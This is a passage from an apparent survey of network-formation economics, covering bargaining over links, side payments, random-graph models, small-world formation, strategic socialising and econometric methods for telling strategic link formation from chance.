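Bargaining therefore creates an inefficiency at costs between 0.25 and 0.333. With equal bargaining power, the complete network is the only stable one in that range, although the line is efficient. Without payments, the line would be the only stable network at every cost between 0.25 and 0.5. Bargaining can help at higher costs. The line remains efficient up to a cost of 0.625, but without payments agent 2 would cut its links once the cost exceeds 0.5. With equal bargaining power, the line is stable at every cost from 0.333 to 0.667, though above 0.5 the empty network is stable too.

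Jackson and Wolinsky find a similar distortion inside a firm. Suppose the three agents are workers, the network describes who communicates with whom, and each worker bargains with the firm over wages. With the same numbers, the line produces 1.3 and leaves the firm a profit of 0.392. The complete network produces 1.2 but leaves a profit of 0.400, because the middle worker is no longer hard to replace and their wage drops from 0.392 to 0.267. The firm therefore prefers the complete network, even though it produces less.

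The example from the impossibility theorem shows how much depends on the rule. A network is again worth 1 with one link, 13/12 with two and 1 with three.

| Allocation rule | Payoffs of agents 1, 2 and 3 in the line | Next change | Stable network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division within components | 0.361, 0.361, 0.361 | 2 cuts a link and gets 0.5 | A single link | 1 |
| Myerson value | 0.194, 0.694, 0.194 | 1 and 3 link and get 0.333 each | Complete | 1 |
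| Equal division among everyone | 0.361, 0.361, 0.361 | None | Line | 1.083 |

Equal division within components gives the middle agent too little, so the network ends up with too few links. The Myerson value gives the middle agent so much that the others add a link to avoid paying. The links and their values are the same in both cases, and the loss is 1/12 under both rules.

Jackson also questions whether the Myerson value is a sensible description of bargaining when agents can change the network. The value depends only on what the existing network and its parts are worth, not on networks that would need new links. If the line {12, 23} and its two single links are worth 1 each and all other networks are worth nothing, agent 2 is indispensable. If instead every network with links is worth 1, anyone could take agent 2's place. The Myerson value gives agent 2 a share of 2/3 in the line in both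 cases.

Jackson proposes a rule based on the best network each group could form, which gives everyone 1/3 in the second case. But the rule isn't component balanced. Whenever the value of a network depends only on its shape, the rule divides it equally among everyone, so it has the same problem with groups that would rather leave.

### Payments for particular links

An allocation rule fixes everyone's payoff in advance. Bloch and Jackson instead let agents offer or demand money for particular links, and they vary what agents can pay for. In the simplest version, agents can pay only for their own links. They announce their offers and demands at the same time, and a link forms if one partner's offer covers the other's demand.

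These payments are enough to keep the star of four together at a cost of 0.55. The centre loses 0.05 on each link, and an outer agent gains 0.45 from its link, so any payment between those amounts satisfies both. The same holds in larger groups. The joint gain of the centre and an outer agent from their link is

2δ + (n − 2)δ² − 2c

which is positive exactly when the star is better than having no links. The other outer agents also benefit from the link and contribute nothing to it, but their contributions aren't needed. Bloch and Jackson prove that payments between partners can support an efficient network whenever the benefit of a contact depends only on distance and never rises with it.

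However, such payments do not ensure that the star forms. The empty network is also an equilibrium, because two agents who formed the first link would jointly lose 0.1.

In the case of the three friends, payments to the centre broke up the line because, with equal bargaining power, agents 1 and 3 stop paying agent 2 as soon as they link to each other. In Bloch and Jackson's game, by contrast, each payment belongs to a particular link and continues as long as that link exists. A link between agents 1 and 3 would save them nothing and cost each of them 0.05, so they would not form it. Payments to a go-between therefore keep a network stable only if agents can't renegotiate them after finding another route.

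Payments between partners can also support efficient networks when externalities are negative or zero, if losing several links at once lowers an agent's payoff by at least as much as the separate losses added together. But with negative externalities, the equilibrium may hold only because pairs who would gain from a link that harms others fail to coordinate on forming it.

### Paying for other agents' links

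Payments between two partners cannot sustain their link when only an agent outside it gains enough to fund them. In the earlier example of a line, agent 1 gains 2, agent 2 gains nothing and agent 3 loses 1, so agent 2 has no gain to compensate agent 3 with. If agent 1 can subsidise the link 23, any amount between 1 and 2 compensates agent 3 without leaving agent 1 worse off. Such subsidies let agents pay for positive externalities from links they are not part of.

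Payments don't always make efficient networks stable, because an agent may be able to withdraw a subsidy and cut a link at the same time. In another of Bloch and Jackson's examples, three agents each get 1 in the complete network, which is efficient. If two agents cut their link, they get 1.2 each and the third gets 0.1. If only one link remains, its two partners get 1.1 each.

To keep the complete network, each agent must pay the other two a total of 0.4 to maintain the link between them. If everyone does so and the recipients split the money equally, each agent pays 0.4 and receives 0.4, so its payoff stays at 1. But agent 1 can stop paying, which makes link 23 disappear, and cut its own link to agent 2. Its payoff then rises to 1.3, because it gets 1.1 from its link to agent 3 and the 0.2 that agent 2 still pays it for that link. Bloch and Jackson show that no other set of payments supports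 the complete network either.

Agents can solve this problem by making their offers depend on the whole network. Such offers also help in the earlier example without externalities, even if no agent pays another. In that example, agent 1 gets 2 with one link and 1 with two, while the other agents get −2 with one link and 0 with two. Agents 2 and 3 can make their links conditional on all three links forming. If agent 1 refuses one of its links, it loses both and gets 0 instead of 1.

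Conditional offers can also replace subsidies from third parties within a component. In the line where agent 3 needs compensation, agent 1 can pay agent 2 on condition that both links form, and agent 2 can pass the money on. If agents can make conditional offers and subsidise links they don't belong to, they can support every efficient network in which agents without links get a payoff of zero.

To make offers conditional on the whole network, four agents would have to state their offers for each of the 63 networks with at least one link, and ten agents for more than 35 trillion. They would also need to observe other agents' links and enforce contracts that depend on them. A few firms might manage this for a few important links, but the members of a large social network could not. Conditional offers can also support inefficient networks. Even if agents can pay only their own partners, any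 network can be an equilibrium as long as no component has a negative total payoff. Some of these networks would not be stable if pairs of agents could change their offers together.

### Paying agents not to link

None of these payments stops two agents from forming a link that benefits them and harms others. Bloch and Jackson illustrate this with four agents. If agents 1 and 2 form the only link, they get 3 each and the others get nothing. If agents 3 and 4 also link, everyone gets 1, and the total falls from 6 to 4. All other networks are worth nothing. The second link gives agents 3 and 4 a gain of 1 each but reduces the payoffs of agents 1 and 2 by 2 each, so agents 1 and 2 could afford to pay them not to form it.

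Bloch and Jackson prove that agents can support any efficient network if they can pay others both to form links and not to form them, and can make these payments depend on the whole network. No two agents then gain by changing their offers for the link between them.

In the patent race with four firms, such payments would barely work. If the firms start in two separate partnerships, firms 2 and 3 would gain 0.0557 each by linking, and firms 1 and 4 would lose 0.0571 each. Firms 1 and 4 could pay firms 2 and 3 not to link, but they would be only 0.0014 each better off for doing so. They would also have to make similar agreements about the three other missing links. Each additional firm adds more pairs that could link, and every such link would harm all the firms outside it.

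### Bargaining while links form

Agents may also settle their shares while deciding whom to link to. In Currarini and Morelli (2000), *Network formation with sequential demands*, agents move in a fixed order. Each announces whom it is willing to link to and what payoff it demands. Links that both partners want form a provisional network, and each component survives only if it is worth at least as much as its members demand in total. Otherwise all its links disappear.

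Currarini and Morelli prove that every equilibrium is efficient if the total payoff falls whenever removing a link splits a component or leaves an agent unlinked. The example from the impossibility theorem meets this condition, since the line is worth more than a single link and a single link is worth more than none. So bargaining during link formation leads to the efficient network in this example, even though no anonymous, component-balanced rule can make that network stable.

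Suppose the agents move in the order 1, 2, 3. Agent 1 demands 13/24, half the value of the line. If it asked for more, agent 2 could demand slightly less than agent 1, link only to agent 3 and leave agent 1 out. Agent 2 also demands 13/24, which leaves nothing for agent 3. Agent 3 can do no better by refusing, and the line forms.

Agents 1 and 2 do well only because they move first, so the outcome depends on who the agents are as well as on their positions. It also depends on nobody being able to reopen the negotiations. Otherwise, agent 3 could offer to form a pair with agent 1 in which agent 1 gets 0.6 and agent 3 gets 0.4. No other division of the 13/12 would prevent such offers, because at least one pair would always get no more than about 0.722 in total and could get 1 by leaving the third agent out.

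Bloch and Jackson make this objection in general terms and think such games are more useful for showing that bargaining matters than for describing how networks form. Jackson also points out that early movers have power because the game has a fixed end, and considers it unclear whether the result would hold if agents could revise their demands.

The result still holds if agents make a separate demand for each link, but Currarini and Morelli find that it does not extend to games in which agents can demand only a percentage of the total. When demands are fixed amounts, an agent that moves early can claim everything beyond what the others need to take part, so it wants the total to be as large as possible.

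This kind of bargaining can account for externalities within a component, because the members' demands cannot add up to more than the component's total value. It does not account for harm that one component does to another, because Currarini and Morelli assume there is none. Rival firms with no partners in common would still need some way to pay each other not to form links.

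## Random graphs: networks formed by chance

The models so far derive a network from what agents want. A random-graph model instead assigns a probability to every possible network, and its agents have no payoffs and make no choices. Economists use random-graph models as a benchmark for real networks, and some now build them into models of choice.

### Independent links

In the simplest random-graph model, G(n, p), each pair of n agents is linked with probability p, independently of all other pairs. Most authors name it after Erdős and Rényi, but Hellmann and Staudigl (2012), in *Evolution of Social networks*, credit it to Gilbert. Erdős and Rényi's own version fixes the total number of links.

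An agent has n − 1 possible partners, so the probability that it has exactly k links is

(n − 1)! / [k! × (n − 1 − k)!] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − 1 − k)

In a random graph with n nodes, where each pair is linked independently with probability p, the average degree (number of links per node) is z = (n − 1)p. When n is large and p is small, the probability that a node has degree k is close to e^(−z) × z^k / k!, the Poisson distribution. Most degrees then lie near the average, and very high ones almost never occur.

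The average degree also determines whether the network holds together. Let q be the share of agents in the largest component. An agent is outside that component only if all its partners are outside it too, which in a large network gives

1 − q = e^(−zq)

If z is 1 or less, the only solution is q = 0, and the network consists of many small components. If z is above 1, a "giant component" appears. It contains 58 percent of the agents at an average degree of 1.5, 80 percent at 2 and 94 percent at 3. A second component of similar size is very unlikely, because at least one of the many pairs of agents across the two components would almost certainly be linked.

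Connecting everyone takes many more links. Even at an average degree of 3, about 5 percent of agents have no links. With n agents and an average degree of z, the expected number without links is about n × e^(−z), which falls to one when z reaches the natural logarithm of n. For a million agents, that is about 14 links each on average.

Clustering is the probability that two partners of the same agent are linked to each other. In G(n, p) it is p, since a shared partner does not make a link any more likely. Clustering in real social networks is very different. Jackson (2005), in *The Economics of Social Networks*, reports on a network of 81,217 economists, where two people are linked if they have written a paper together. They have 1.7 co-authors on average, so G(n, p) correctly predicts one giant component. The largest component has 33,027 members and the second largest only 30. But the model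 puts 69 percent of economists in the largest component, compared with the actual 41 percent, and predicts clustering of about 0.00002, compared with the actual 0.16.

### Shortcuts, popular agents and friends of friends

Later random-graph models add features that G(n, p) lacks. In 1998, Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz started from a circle in which each agent is linked to the two nearest agents on either side. Half of all pairs of an agent's partners are linked, so clustering is 0.5, but with 1,000 agents the largest distance is 250 links. Watts and Strogatz then moved a few links to randomly chosen agents. If each link moves with a probability of 1 percent, a triangle keeps all three of its links with probability 0.97, so clustering hardly changes. But about 20 links become shortcuts across the circle, and each shortens the paths between whole neighbourhoods. The resulting network, known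 as a "small world", has both high clustering and short distances. But the model does not produce realistic degrees, because nearly everyone still has about four links.

Preferential attachment produces very unequal degrees. Agents arrive one at a time, and each forms m links to existing agents, with probabilities proportional to the links those agents already have. Price used this idea in 1976 to explain citations, since researchers who look for papers in reference lists are more likely to find those that are already widely cited. In a standard approximation, the i-th agent to arrive has degree m × √(t/i) after t arrivals, so the oldest agents have the most links, and the share of agents with more than k links is (m/k)². If each newcomer forms two links, the average degree is 4, and one agent in 400 has more than 40 links. In G(n, p) with the same average degree, such an agent would practically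 never occur. But preferential attachment produces almost no clustering in large networks.

Jackson and Rogers (2007), in *Meeting Strangers and Friends of Friends*, obtain both features from one process. A newcomer meets some existing agents at random and finds others among their partners. Agents with many links are easier to find in this second way, which makes degrees unequal. Clustering arises because a newcomer often links to an agent and to one of that agent's partners, which completes a triangle. If r is the number of links formed at random for each link formed through this search, and m is the average degree, the probability of having k links is proportional to

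(k + rm)^−(2 + r)

When r is low, a few agents have very many links, and when it is high, links form almost entirely at random. Jackson reports estimates of r for six networks, where the formula accounts for 93 to 99 percent of the variation in degrees.

| Network | Agents | Average degree | Clustering | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages of one university | 325,729 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Citations among papers on small worlds | 396 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
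| Co-authorship among economists | 81,217 | 1.7 | 0.16 | 3.5 |
| Ham radio operators | 44 | 3.5 | 0.06 | 5 |
| Friendships among prisoners | 67 | 2.7 | 0.001 | 590 |
| Romances at a high school | 572 | 0.84 | 0 | 1,000 |

By this estimate, only a third of the links between web pages formed at random, compared with nearly all the friendships in the prison. The lack of clustering in the high school has a separate cause. Most of the romances were between a boy and a girl, so three students could hardly form a triangle.

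In these richer models, and in the exponential random graphs that researchers fit to data on real networks, one link can make another more likely. This dependence is purely statistical. The models contain no payoffs, and therefore no link externalities. If a link between agents 1 and 2 raises the chance of a link between 1 and 3, agent 3 neither gains nor loses anything.

### Three agents under both approaches

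Three agents can form eight networks. If each link forms independently with probability p = 1/2, each network has a probability of 1/8, so the probabilities of zero, one, two and three links are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. These probabilities don't depend on what links cost.

In the connections model, the cost of a link determines the outcome. The table gives the total payoff of each network at three costs, with δ = 0.5. With three agents, a two-link network is a star.

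| Network | Probability at p = 1/2 | Total at c = 0.2 | Total at c = 0.3 | Total at c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One link | 3/8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Star | 3/8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Complete | 1/8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Average over the random graph | | 1.09 | 0.79 | −0.11 |
| Stable network | | Complete | Star | Empty |

At costs of 0.2 and 0.3, the stable network is also the efficient one. At 0.6 the star is still efficient, but its centre would lose 0.1 on each link, so no links form.

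The averages in the table use payoffs from the connections model, since G(3, 1/2) alone gives no reason to call one network better than another. Some researchers do add payoffs to random graphs. Jackson describes work by Kakade, Kearns and colleagues in which buyers and sellers trade over a randomly formed network. Prices are the same everywhere if links form independently and are common enough, but generally differ under preferential attachment. The traders' payoffs depend on the network, but the traders cannot change their links in response.

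The two approaches also differ in whether they can be used to predict a policy's effects. Suppose each link costs each partner 0.6 and the government pays each partner 0.15 per link. Agents then face a cost of 0.45, at which the star is the only stable network, so the subsidy moves them from no links to the efficient network. The star's total payoff is 0.1 after deducting the 0.6 that the government spends. In the random-graph model, the subsidy has no effect unless the modeller assumes that it changes p, and the model provides no basis for choosing the size of that change.

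Even choosing p freely would not help here. At a cost of 0.6, a link loses its two partners 0.2 between them, and two unlinked agents with a common partner get 0.5. The expected payoff per pair is therefore

−0.2p + 0.5p²(1 − p)

which is negative for every p above zero. The star is worth having because its two links meet at one agent. Independent links produce that arrangement too rarely to make up for the cases in which a single link or all three form.

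### Matching networks and explaining them

One advantage of random graphs is that a model with one or two parameters can match the degrees, distances and clustering of a network of thousands of agents. Researchers rarely attempt this with models of choice. Where they have solved such models, the predicted networks are often stars, circles or complete networks, which hardly resemble a real society. Jackson attributes this partly to the assumption that all agents are alike, which leaves little reason for irregular networks to form. Models of choice can also predict too many outcomes, such as the seven stable networks of the four friends at a cost of 0.3.

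Jackson's main criticism of random-graph models is that they explain how a network might have formed but not why. Researchers tend to design a process to fit the features they already know about, and need a new process to match another feature.

Random graphs leave out agents' reasons for forming ties, which mattered in the marriages between leading families in Florence in the 1430s. Among the 15 families Padgett and Ansell studied, the average family had marriage ties to 2.5 others, while the Medici had ties to six. In G(n, p) with the same average, the chance that at least one family has six or more ties is about one in three, so the Medici's number of ties is not very surprising. But patriarchs arranged these marriages, partly as political alliances, and Padgett and Ansell trace the Medici's political control to their position as the only family connecting otherwise separate parts of the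 elite. A random graph can produce a family in such a position, but it does not explain why a family would seek it or what the other families would lose as a result.

### Random meetings and occasional errors

*A Dynamic Model of Network Formation* (Watts, 2001) combines chance and choice. Agents meet at random, and those who meet decide whether to have a link. They base this decision on their payoffs in the connections model and think only one step ahead.

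The lecture notes *Evolution of Networks* (2008) work out where this process ends for four agents with δ = 0.5 and a cost of 0.3. Agents start without links, and the first two to meet form one. With probability 4/5, the next link joins one of them to a newcomer, making a line of three. Otherwise it connects the other two agents. A line of three becomes a star if the fourth agent meets the middle one first, which has probability 1/3. Otherwise the fourth agent joins at an end, and the line becomes a circle once its two ends meet. The star forms with probability 4/5 × 1/3, or 27 percent, and the circle with probability 73 percent. Both networks are stable, but only the star is efficient.

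The star becomes much less likely in larger groups. It forms directly only if every newcomer meets the centre before anyone else. The chance of this is 27 percent with four agents, 5 percent with five and about three in ten million with ten. Agents might still reach a star indirectly, but Watts proved that the overall probability tends to zero as the group grows, for any link cost between δ − δ² and δ. The star is efficient and stable throughout this range, so agents would keep it if they had it. Large groups rarely form one because each agent accepts any worthwhile link that comes along, and nothing directs them all to the same centre.

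Jackson and Watts add occasional errors, in which a link forms or disappears against the agents' wishes. No network then lasts forever, but agents spend more time in some networks than in others. If 1 percent of decisions go wrong, the four agents are in a circle 82 percent of the time and in a star 12 percent. As errors become rarer, these shares approach 88 and 12 percent.

These shares depend on how easily an error leads from one shape to the other, not on the starting network. After an error in a star, agents end up in a circle two times out of three, but after an error in a circle they reach a star only about 9 percent of the time. For instance, if someone cuts a link in the circle, the agents at the ends of the resulting line link up again.

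In this example, both shapes keep a positive share however rare errors become. Jackson and Watts show that in other cases only inefficient networks do, even though an efficient one is stable without errors. To find the networks that keep a positive share, one normally counts the errors needed to get from each stable network to the others. Tercieux and Vannetelbosch (2004), in *A Characterization of Stochastically Stable Networks*, offer a shortcut, a stricter form of pairwise stability that at most one network can satisfy. If a network satisfies it, agents will be in that network almost all the time. The four friends have no such network, since both of their shapes keep a positive share.

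Chance can also limit which agents a newcomer knows about. In *The formation of networks with local spillovers and limited observability* (2016), each newcomer sees a random sample of existing agents and their partners, as in the friends-of-friends process, but then chooses links for the information they bring. The benefit of a link depends on the other agent's degree, so agents have a reason to care about popularity, whereas preferential attachment assumes that they do. In *Nestedness in Networks* (König, Tessone and Zenou, 2012), agents choose partners by how central they are, while existing links expire at random. The resulting networks are nested, like the equilibria of Hiller's congestion model.

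### Why small worlds form

Watts and Strogatz showed that a network can combine high clustering with short distances. In *The Economics of Small Worlds*, Jackson and Rogers (2005) give a reason to expect this combination when agents choose their links. They change only the costs in the connections model. Agents live on "islands", which may stand for places, professions or anything else that people share, and links cost little within an island but much more between islands.

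Suppose there are two islands with five agents each, δ = 0.95, and a link costs 0.04 within an island and 2 between islands. Within each island, everyone links to everyone else, because a direct link raises the value of a partner's news by at least 0.0475, which is more than the link costs. The first link between the islands gives each of its two agents one new contact at distance one and four at distance two. These are worth 4.56 in total to each agent, which exceeds the cost of 2, so the link forms. A second link between two other agents would then shorten some distances from three to two or one, but it does not form because it is worth only 0.23 to each of them.

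The resulting network is a small world, with average clustering of 0.92 and no two agents more than three links apart. The bridge also benefits the other eight agents, who pay nothing for it.

This account places shortcuts differently from random rewiring. Random rewiring can put two shortcuts side by side, whereas agents who pay for them would not build the second. Researchers can look for this difference in data, at least where they know which links are expensive.

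### Choosing how much to socialise

New students or people at a conference often don't know anyone yet, so they can't choose particular partners, only how much time to spend meeting people. *Strategic Random Networks* (Golub and Livne, 2010) models this decision. When all agents choose the same effort, each pair becomes friends with the same probability, independently of other pairs. The result is G(n, p), but with p determined by costs and benefits instead of fixed in advance.

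An agent gets v₁ from each friend and v₂ from each friend of a friend, and an agent with F expected friends pays a cost of (c/2) × F². One more friend therefore costs about cF. In a sparse network, where friends have few other friends in common, a new friend brings v₁ and also v₂ for each of that friend's own F friends. In equilibrium, cost and benefit are equal:

v₁ + v₂F = cF, so F = v₁/(c − v₂)

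This works only while v₂ is below c. If v₂ is above c, the benefit of another friend grows faster than the cost, and agents make more friends until so many of their friends' friends overlap that a new one adds little. The number of friends is then close to

√(n × ln(v₂/c))

A small change in v₂ can thus transform the network. Suppose there are a million agents, with c = 0.5 and v₁ = 1. If v₂ is 0.4, agents have about 10 friends on average, and a few dozen have none. If v₂ is 0.6, the average is about 430, and the network is almost certainly connected, with no two agents more than three links apart. The value of direct friends, v₁, does not affect where the switch occurs.

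Agents socialise too little, because a new friendship also gives their existing friends a friend of a friend. Counting this benefit doubles the term v₂F, so the efficient number of friends in a sparse network is v₁/(c − 2v₂). The efficient network becomes dense once v₂ exceeds c/2. When v₂ is between c/2 and c, the loss is very large. At v₂ = 0.4, for example, agents have 10 friends when about 690 would be best, and this gap grows with the size of the group.

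Differences between agents can help a group reach the dense network. Golub and Livne call 1/c an agent's sociability, S, and show that the switch occurs when v₂ equals the average of S divided by the average of S². If every agent has a sociability of 2, the threshold is 0.5. If half have a sociability of 1 and half have 3, the threshold falls to 0.4, because very sociable agents give their friends access to many others.

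Golub and Livne suggest that this could explain the rapid effect of sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn, which show people their friends' friends and so raise v₂. This explanation is not established, because such sites also make it easier to keep up with direct friends, which would also increase socialising.

*Anonymous Network Formation* (Arieli, Baumann and Hann-Caruthers, 2026) applies the same idea to Bala and Goyal's two-way model with decay. Each agent decides how many links to pay for, and the partners are drawn at random. In every equilibrium that is robust to small mistakes, agents choose a single number of links or randomise between two neighbouring numbers, such as three and four. The resulting network resembles G(n, p), but its links are not independent. For example, if an agent pays for exactly three links and one goes to agent 1, the agent is less likely to have a link to agent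 2.

With δ = 0.5, large groups behave differently in three ranges of link cost. Below 0.25, agents link to a fixed share of the others. At a cost of 0.2, each agent pays for links to about a fifth of the group, although everyone would be better off if each paid for links to three fifths. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the number of links per agent grows roughly with the square root of n, and any two agents are still at most two links apart. Above 0.5, there is still an equilibrium with this square-root growth, but there is also one in which agents pay for only a few links however large the group is. The empty network is an equilibrium in this range too.

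At link costs above 0.25, the best anonymous strategy is for each agent to link to everyone with a very small probability and otherwise to nobody. Among 10,000 agents, a probability of 0.001 produces about ten centres, meaning agents who link to everyone, and the chance of having none is less than one in 20,000. With at least one centre, everyone is within two links of everyone else. News is then worth about 2,500 to each agent, while the links of ten centres cost only about 5 per agent even when each link costs 0.5. Arieli and colleagues show that, as the group grows, such strategies achieve almost the same welfare as the best network a planner could design. A random process can therefore produce an almost efficient network if it selects the centres instead of selecting each link separately. But self-interested agents would not follow this strategy, because an agent who expects someone else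 to be a centre gains only 0.25 per link by becoming another one, which is less than the link costs.

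## Telling choice from chance in observed networks

In many social networks, two friends of the same person are much more likely to be friends with each other than two people picked at random. One explanation is that people value having friends in common, so each friendship changes what other friendships are worth. But the same pattern can arise when nobody cares about anyone else's links.

Suppose a population consists of two large groups of equal size. Two agents in the same group are linked with probability 0.2, and agents in different groups are never linked. About half of all pairs are in the same group, so the density, the share of all pairs that are linked, is about 0.1. Any two partners of the same agent belong to the same group, so they are linked with probability 0.2. Clustering is therefore about twice what it would be at the same density in G(n, p), the random graph in which every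 pair has the same chance of a link. Yet each link forms independently of the others, and agents don't care whether they have a partner in common.

### Three sources of clustering

The clustering in this example comes from homophily, the tendency of people to link to others of the same age, religion or school class. One agent's partners are therefore similar too, so they also tend to link to each other.

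Differences in sociability can have the same effect. Suppose half of the agents are sociable and half are shy. Two sociable agents are linked with probability 0.27, a sociable and a shy agent with probability 0.06, and two shy agents with probability 0.01. Density is again 0.1 and clustering 0.2, because most of any agent's partners are sociable, and sociable agents often link to each other. Graham (2014), in *An econometric model of link formation with degree heterogeneity*, allows for such differences even when researchers cannot observe them, and shows that conventional measures of homophily can be biased if they omit these differences.

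The third source is a payoff that depends on other agents' links. For example, two people may trust each other more if a mutual friend would hear of any cheating.

With enough data, the first two sources are easy to tell apart. In the two-group example, all agents have about the same number of links, whereas in the other example, sociable agents are linked to 16.5 percent of the population and shy agents to 3.5 percent. The third source is harder to isolate because researchers rarely observe everything that makes people similar or sociable. Gao and Li (2026) point out in *Single-Network Finite-Sample Inference in Strategic Network Formation Models* that the third source matters for policy. If a school introduces a few pupils to each other, further friendships follow only if links affect each other's value.

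### A model of a single link

Most researchers start from a random-utility model, in which the value of a link has a part that they can describe and a part that looks random to them. In a simple version, the value of the link ij is

v_ij(g) = β × x_ij + a_i + a_j + γ × s_ij(g) − ε_ij

and the link exists if this value is not negative. The term x_ij describes traits, such as whether i and j attend the same class, and a_i and a_j measure how sociable the two agents are. The term s_ij(g) describes their position in the network, for instance how many friends they have in common. The noise ε_ij stands for everything else that keeps these two agents apart. If γ is zero, links elsewhere have no influence on this one.

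Researchers choose s_ij to suit the question. Menzel (2015), in *Strategic Network Formation with Many Agents*, includes the number of links each agent has and whether the two agents share a partner. Only some of these terms depend on other agents' decisions. An agent with many friends may have little time for another, but it chose those friends itself, so this effect is not an externality.

The coefficient γ measures an effect on incentives. If a link between j and k changes i's gain from linking to j, it must also change i's payoff, either when i and j are linked or when they are not. A nonzero γ of this kind therefore implies an externality in at least one of those cases, but does not establish whether outsiders gain or lose. A positive γ could mean that the link jk helps i more when i is linked to j, or that it harms i less. γ can also be zero when externalities are large, as in the earlier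 example where every link between two others lowers an agent's payoff by 1.

### Why a simple regression fails

Comparing how often pairs with more and fewer friends in common are linked can overstate the effect of common friends, even after controlling for the pairs' traits, because common friends are themselves a result of choices. Suppose agents 1 and 2 get on unusually well and form a link, and agent 2 is already linked to agent 3. Agents 1 and 3 now have a friend in common, which may lead them to link as well. Agent 3 is then a common friend of agents 1 and 2, and a regression would attribute their link to agent 3, even though it formed because they got on well.

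The second obstacle is that the same payoffs can support several stable networks. Suppose that, among three agents, a link is worth a combined −1 to the two agents it connects if they have no friend in common, and 2 if they do. The empty network is stable because a first link would be worth −1. The complete network is also stable because each of its links is worth 2. The payoffs alone do not determine which of the two a researcher will observe, so they do not give the probability of the data. Listing all stable networks is rarely feasible. Gao, Li and Xu (2026) note in *Tractable Identification of Strategic Network Formation Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* that thirty agents can form 2⁴³⁵ networks.

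### Sequential meetings and exponential random graphs

One solution is to model how agents arrive at a network. In *A Structural Model of Dense Network Formation*, Mele (2017) assumes that agents meet at random, one pair at a time, and revise their links without looking ahead. *Network Data* describes a related model by Mele and Zhu for two-sided links, in which partners can pay each other and the noise in their preferences is redrawn at each meeting. Under certain conditions on payoffs, a single function Q of the network, called a potential, changes by exactly the partners' gain or loss whenever a link changes. Q is a stricter version of the function that rules out cycles of improving steps.

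The process then settles into a long-run distribution in which the probability of a network g is proportional to e^Q(g). This is an exponential random graph model, a type of model that statisticians had long used without deriving it from choices. As De Paula (2020), in *Econometric Models of Network Formation*, sets it out, the general form is

probability of g = exp[α₁S₁(g) + α₂S₂(g) + … ] / (the same expression summed over all networks)

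where S₁, S₂ and so on count features of the network, such as links and triangles. If only links count, the model reduces to G(n, p).

For the three agents above, Q is −1 for each link, plus 3 if the links form a triangle. The next table compares the resulting probabilities with those we would get if links formed independently and the average number of links were the same.

| Network | Q | Probability, exponential random graph | Probability, independent links |
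|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 28.5% | 15.2% |
| One link | −1 | 31.4% | 39.8% |
| Two links | −2 | 11.6% | 34.9% |
| Complete | 0 | 28.5% | 10.2% |

The two stable networks are the peaks of Q, and their combined probability is 57 percent. *A Structural Model of Business Card Exchange Networks* (2021) uses the same connection to find networks that are pairwise stable with transfers, and allows for unobserved types of user.

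This approach gives each network a definite probability, which makes estimation possible in principle. *A model of inter-organizational network formation* (2021) interprets the estimated coefficients as firms' marginal payoffs, assuming that the observed network comes from the long-run distribution. A researcher with one snapshot cannot easily check whether the process has run long enough to reach that distribution.

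Mele also proves that if externalities are zero or positive, the network becomes indistinguishable from one with independent links as the number of agents grows, which limits what researchers can learn from the model. The intuition is that in a large, dense network with no groups, all pairs have nearly the same number of friends in common. With 1,000 agents and a link probability of 0.3, a typical pair has about 90, give or take 9. Shared friends then give every pair roughly the same reason to link, so the externality looks like a lower cost of linking.

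Gao and colleagues note that exponential random graphs are prone to degeneracy, a practical problem in which a fitted model may give nearly all its probability to networks that are almost empty or almost complete. The three-agent example already has peaks at both extremes.

Even a potential that fits the data well does not measure welfare. In a model of research partnerships by Hsieh, König and Liu, presented in Schrimpf's (2024) lecture slides *Network formation*, firms choose partners and output, and two competitors with outputs q_i and q_j each lower the other's profits by b × q_i × q_j. Total profits include this loss twice, once for each firm, but the potential includes it only once, because each firm considers only its own loss when choosing output. The firms' choices therefore tend towards networks and outputs with a high potential, which need not be those with the highest total profits.

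*An Empirical Model for Strategic Network Formation*, by Christakis, Fowler and colleagues, uses a different sequential model, in which randomly chosen pairs get an opportunity to link and take it if both benefit. Schrimpf's slides describe an application to 669 students at one high school, who had 1,541 friendships. Each pair meets exactly once, and the value of a friend may depend on that friend's popularity and on how close the two students already are in the network. Since nobody knows the order in which the 223,446 pairs met, the estimation averages over possible orders. The model avoids the problem of several stable networks, but only because students never reconsider, so a friendship formed early stays in place even if later ones make it unattractive.

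### Working with several stable networks

Other researchers make no assumption about how agents end up in one stable network rather than another. They usually get a range of possible values for γ instead of a single estimate.

In the example with three agents, suppose the value of each link also includes random noise from a standard logistic distribution, drawn once and known to the agents. A pair then wants to link with probability 0.27 if they have no friend in common and 0.88 if they do. The complete network is stable if all three pairs would want their link with a friend in common, which has probability 0.88³, or 68 percent. It is the only stable network if at least two of the pairs would also want their link without a friend in common, which has probability 15 percent. Whatever determines which stable network forms, the complete network must therefore appear between 15 and 68 percent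 of the time. If friends in common had no value, and nothing else changed, it would appear only 2 percent of the time.

Sheng (2020) applies such limits to small parts of larger networks, according to Gao and Li. A researcher keeps every combination of parameters whose limits fit how often these subnetworks appear in the data. The method needs no rule for choosing among stable networks, but its statistical guarantees require data on many separate networks, such as friendships in many schools. It also leaves out unobserved differences in sociability, so a researcher could mistake clustering caused by those differences for a taste for friends in common.

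De Paula, Richards-Shubik and Tamer (2018) sort agents by network type, which combines an agent's traits with the pattern of links around it. One type might be a girl with two friends who are also friends with each other. For given payoff parameters, some agents would keep this position and others would prefer to change a link. The parameters are plausible only if agents can be assigned to positions they would keep so that the share of each type matches the data. This replaces a search over whole networks with a search over types, but Gao and Li point out that it requires limits on how many links agents have and how far away a link can matter. If agents cared about everyone they could reach, as in the connections model, there would be far too many types to search.

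Menzel instead simplifies the problem by letting the number of agents grow. Each agent then has many potential partners, and similar agents face similar choices, so a few averages summarise how the rest of the network affects a decision. These averages must be consistent with the choices they lead to. More than one set of averages may be consistent, so the approximation still allows several stable outcomes. Researchers can then work with the frequency of links between agents with given traits and positions, using data from one large network.

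The approximation also allows some welfare analysis. If only traits matter, an agent's expected surplus equals its expected number of partners, in units set by the noise. However, the theory assumes a larger deduction from payoffs for each link as the population grows, so that agents don't keep adding links. Gao and Li note that the version published in 2026 does not cover payoffs from friends in common.

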